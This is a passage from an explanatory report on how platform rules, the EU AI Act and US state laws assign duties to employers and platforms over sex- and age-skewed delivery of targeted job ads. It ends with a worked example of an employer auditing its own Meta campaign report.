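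It is doubtful whether such a framework would cover job ads. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists children's wellbeing, online safety, misinformation, public health and national security as the subjects that researchers need data for. Not being shown a vacancy because of one's sex is discrimination, but a court might not treat it as a matter of online safety. For now, a British researcher investigating why Global Witness's mechanic ad went almost entirely to men in the UK would have to rely on Article 40 and on data about users in the EU.

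## Duties on employers who buy targeted job ads

Employers who buy job ads already have some of the delivery data that a researcher may wait eight months to get from a platform. They choose the audience, the pictures and the objective, and Facebook reports to them the age and sex of the people the ad reached. Discrimination law also applies much more clearly to employers than to platforms. Platforms' terms, the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws now require employers to declare, record or check something about the job ads they buy.

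### What the platforms ask of the buyer

Meta requires employers to declare that an ad is for a job, which puts it in the special ad category. Google and LinkedIn used other methods when Nagaraj Rao and Korolova compared the three platforms in 2023.

| | What the employer does | What the platform does | Targeting by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Declares the job ad and accepts a policy against discrimination | Looks for undeclared job ads | Blocked |
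| Google | Accepts a policy on personalised ads, but makes no declaration | May label the ad automatically after reviewing it | Blocked in the US and Canada |
| LinkedIn | Certifies that it will not use the platform to discriminate by age or sex | Relies on the certificate | Open |

Meta's rules still worked this way in May 2026. LinkedIn's position dates from 2023 and may have changed.

Google's method relies on software recognising a job ad, not on the employer's honesty. LinkedIn's certificate would be useful evidence against an employer who broke the promise, but it does not stop an employer from breaking it. One advantage of leaving the targeting open is that an employer could run separate campaigns for women and men with equal budgets. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance their careers ad this way, but Facebook rejected the ad.

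### Job ads without the label

According to Imana and colleagues, Meta checks whether ads concern housing, jobs or credit, and refuses to run those that do without a label saying so. The check misses some ads, since the truckers' lawyers found two unlabelled job ads in 2022. Meta also seems to check only for missing labels, because it ran a hair product ad that Imana and colleagues had labelled as an employment ad.

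No published study appears to have measured how often employers leave the label off. A researcher could estimate this by searching Meta's EU ad library for common job titles and counting the ads aimed at one sex or a limited age range. In countries where Meta applies the category, the label fixes the sex and age settings, so an ad for drivers aimed at men, or at people aged 25 to 40, must have run without it. The count would miss employers who left off the label but kept the default age and sex.

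### Targeted job ads in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the system that places the ad. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which are legal but must meet a set of requirements. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that job ads are on the high-risk list because whoever decides where an ad goes also decides who learns of the vacancy. For example, the Commission classes as high-risk a social media system that collects users' browsing patterns, takes targeting criteria from advertisers and then "identifies and prioritises potential audiences".

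A provider can normally claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and must register the system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Meta's relevance estimator predicts each user's clicks partly from past activity, so Meta could hardly deny that it profiles people.

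The draft leaves three kinds of job advertising outside the rules:

- ads placed by context alone, such as a driving job on a trucking website, where every visitor can see it
- ads whose audience follows directly from a genuine requirement of the job, such as a professional licence
- ads that promote the employer in general and do not relate to a vacancy

Employers could try to use the last exclusion to evade the rules. For example, a haulage firm could advertise itself as a good place to work and link to a page full of vacancies. This should fail because the draft excludes only ads that "do not in practice relate to a vacancy", but an authority would have to follow the link to notice. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of examples, adds that software may optimise the audience of brand ads for engagement and still fall outside the rules.

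The act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. The main duties below apply if the platform is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

| | Platform | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Manage risks and examine the training data for bias | Make sure that data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
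| Records | Keep technical documents for ten years; build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Supervision | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent staff to oversee it; report serious risks |
| Information | Give deployers instructions that describe known risks | Tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
| Registration | Register the system in an EU database | None, unless it is a public authority |

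The employer's duty on data may matter most because it could cover custom audiences, which neither Meta's ad library nor its Variance Reduction System (VRS) reveals. If a haulage firm uploads a list of its current drivers that is 90% male, it is supplying data it controls, and the list hardly represents the people who could do the job. The Commission's draft does not discuss this case.

The duty to inform people works badly for targeted job ads because the people most affected never see the ad. The employer does not know who they are, and a notice inside the ad would not reach them.

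### Whether general ad delivery counts

Meta's delivery system places ads for shoes as well as jobs, so its status depends on the words "intended to be used".

On a narrow reading, the system is not high-risk. Classification depends on the purpose the provider defines, and Meta could define the system's purpose as showing people relevant ads of any kind. The European Commission accepts elsewhere in the draft that software for judging tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory be used to select a self-employed person. On this reading, the high-risk category would include only specialist recruitment advertising software.

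On a broad reading, the system is high-risk because Meta knowingly sells it for job ads. Under the act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions and sales material as well as its technical documents, and Meta has a label and a set of rules for employers. On this reading, Meta also could not treat the tool that takes the employer's targeting as separate from the models that predict clicks and set bids, because the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

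The broad reading seems stronger for Meta and LinkedIn, mainly because the Commission's social media example closely describes their business. A general ad network that bars job ads in its terms would have a better case for the narrow reading. The guidelines are only a draft, and as DLA Piper (2026) points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Meta could avoid the question by refusing job ads in the EU, as it did with political ads in 2025. That would end the skew on Facebook but close off a way many people find work.

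### Whether the employer is a deployer

It is just as unclear whether an employer who buys an ad "uses" the delivery system. The employer starts and stops the campaign, sets the audience and budget, and benefits from the result, which suggests it is a deployer. But Meta runs the software on its own servers, and the employer cannot see the system's predictions. On this reading, Meta is both provider and deployer, and the employer is a customer who has bought advertising space and has no duties under the act.

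If the employer counted as a deployer under the EU AI Act, it would have duties it could barely perform, because it controls no auction logs and its staff can oversee the system only by pausing the ad. But if it counted only as a customer, nobody would be responsible for the list it uploads to target the ad. A sensible court might hold employers to the duties that match what they control, as the act already does for data and logs.

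The narrow reading could give employers the duties of an AI provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If Meta's system is not intended for recruitment, a haulage firm that uses it to recruit might become the provider of a system it has never seen. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to help in such cases unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Legislators presumably did not want a haulage firm to document Meta's algorithm, which is another reason to prefer the broad reading.

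The EU AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI*, an American or British company that uses an AI recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU may also be covered.

### From December 2027

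None of these duties applies yet. The amending law of July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Meta's current system may stay outside the rules even after 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and this exception applies to the employers who use the system as well as to its provider. Platforms revise their ad models often, so a significant change is likely eventually. The amending law does not specify whether retraining a model on new clicks counts as one, and platforms may dispute this first.

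Under the same law, the Commission's AI Office alone will supervise providers of AI systems built into very large platforms, while national authorities will supervise outside deployers. If Meta and an Italian haulage firm both broke the rules over one ad for a driving job, the AI Office would deal with Meta and an Italian authority would deal with the firm. The AI Office can order a provider to explain its system and give access to it, and can act on a complaint. But for a very large platform, it will start from the risk assessments and audits that the platform already produces under the Digital Services Act, which the platform can write in general terms.

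Equality bodies can ask the supervising authority for any document that the act requires, and the authority has to get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If a case like the Dutch one were brought after 2027, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could request Meta's records of how it tested for bias.

The European Union now also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to. This will rarely help employers, because sex and age do not count as sensitive data and one of the conditions forbids giving other parties access to the data. Meta, for example, could not pass users' ethnic origin to an advertiser.

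### American states and New York City

US federal rules on age discrimination already require employers to keep copies of their job ads for a year. These copies do not show who saw the ads. Some state rules on automated decisions require more.

| | Does it cover ad targeting or delivery? | What the employer must keep or disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since October 2025 | Yes, by name | Data from the automated system, for four years | The state's civil rights agency or a court, in a dispute |
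| Illinois, since January 2026 | Probably, as "recruitment" | Notice that it uses AI | Employees |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably not | Notice, and reasons for an unfavourable decision | The person concerned |
| New York City, enforced since July 2023 | No | A yearly bias audit and notice | The public and candidates |

California's civil rights regulations come closest to addressing the problem. Their examples of automated decision systems include software that directs job ads to targeted groups, which clearly covers an employer's targeting and arguably covers the platform's delivery. Employers must keep the records they create or receive, so a haulage firm would have to save its audience settings and campaign report, but not Meta's bids, which it never receives. The regulations also cover agents and employment agencies, including agencies that find applicants through automated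 systems. If a court classed Meta as either, Meta would have to keep the bids itself. The truckers' lawyers make a similar argument under federal law.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, regardless of intent. The Act also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, which Meta already prevents in its job ads. Because the law covers effects, workers in Illinois can bring a kind of claim that federal agencies no longer pursue. But the ban and the law's notice duty both refer to "employees", so it is uncertain how far they protect someone who doesn't work for the employer and never saw the ad.

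Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024, requiring yearly impact assessments for systems that help decide who gets a job. The legislature postponed it and then appears to have replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. Both laws cover consequential decisions about a person, such as a refusal to hire. Choosing who sees an ad probably happens too early to count as such a decision, and an employer has no refusal to explain to someone who never applied.

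New York City's law requires an independent audit that compares how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race. The law covers only tools that screen people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer can use software to find and invite candidates without an audit. An auditor could report that a tool treats men and women equally even if nearly all the applicants are men because of how the platform delivered the ad.

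### What an employer can learn from its own report

Under all these rules, a haulage firm that opened its ad to everyone may be held responsible if the audience was mostly men, because discrimination by effect does not depend on intent. The firm never sees Meta's bids and predictions, which contain the evidence that could clear it or show that its own choices caused the imbalance.

The firm can still check a lot. Suppose it spent €600 on an ad for a driving job, open to all adults around Verona. To estimate the eligible audience, it drafts an ordinary campaign for the same area, notes the audience sizes that Meta's tool gives for men and women separately, and deletes the draft without running it. The other figures come from the campaign report.

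| | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated audience | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50% |
| Reach | 9,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Impressions | 18,000 | 12,000 | 40% |
| Clicks | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| Spending | €360 | €240 | 40% |

Reach is the most important line. The ad reached 15% of the men and 5% of the women, so a man was three times as likely to see it. The gap in impressions is smaller only because the women it reached saw it four times on average and the men twice. VRS's formula, which counts impressions, gives a variance of 0.1, at the 10% limit for American housing ads. A firm that checked only impressions might conclude that nothing was seriously wrong.

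The ad report's other figures cover only the people who saw the ad and the auctions it won. Men and women each clicked on 1% of impressions, which does not support the idea that women were uninterested, but Meta had picked the women who saw the ad, and others might have responded differently. A thousand impressions cost €20 for either sex, but shops may have outbid the firm in many other auctions.

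A second ad helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the firm also advertised for a warehouse clerk in the same area and week, with the same objective and budget, and women made up half of those reached. As in a paired-ad audit, the 25-point difference would then probably come from how Meta's system responded to the two ads. The comparison is cruder than an academic audit, because the jobs need different qualifications and the pictures may differ, but it costs the firm nothing extra.

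The firm could then switch the ad's objective from clicks to reach, raise the daily budget or use other pictures, and see whether women's share rises. It could not target the ad at women, because Meta does not allow job ads aimed at one sex. If the share stayed at 25%, the firm could advertise the job elsewhere, for example on websites where every visitor sees it. It should save the settings and both reports so that it can show a court what it knew and tried.

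The check would not have worked on LinkedIn in 2021, when its reports left out viewers' sex. It also does not work for race on either platform. An employer in Ohio could be paying for an ad that hardly any Black drivers see, and the report would not show this.

Some employers may also prefer not to check for bias, since a claimant could use the results against them. California's regulations weaken this incentive by treating anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the employer's response to the results. A firm that found a problem and did nothing would be worse off than one that changed the campaign, but a firm that never checked could not rely on ignorance as a defence.
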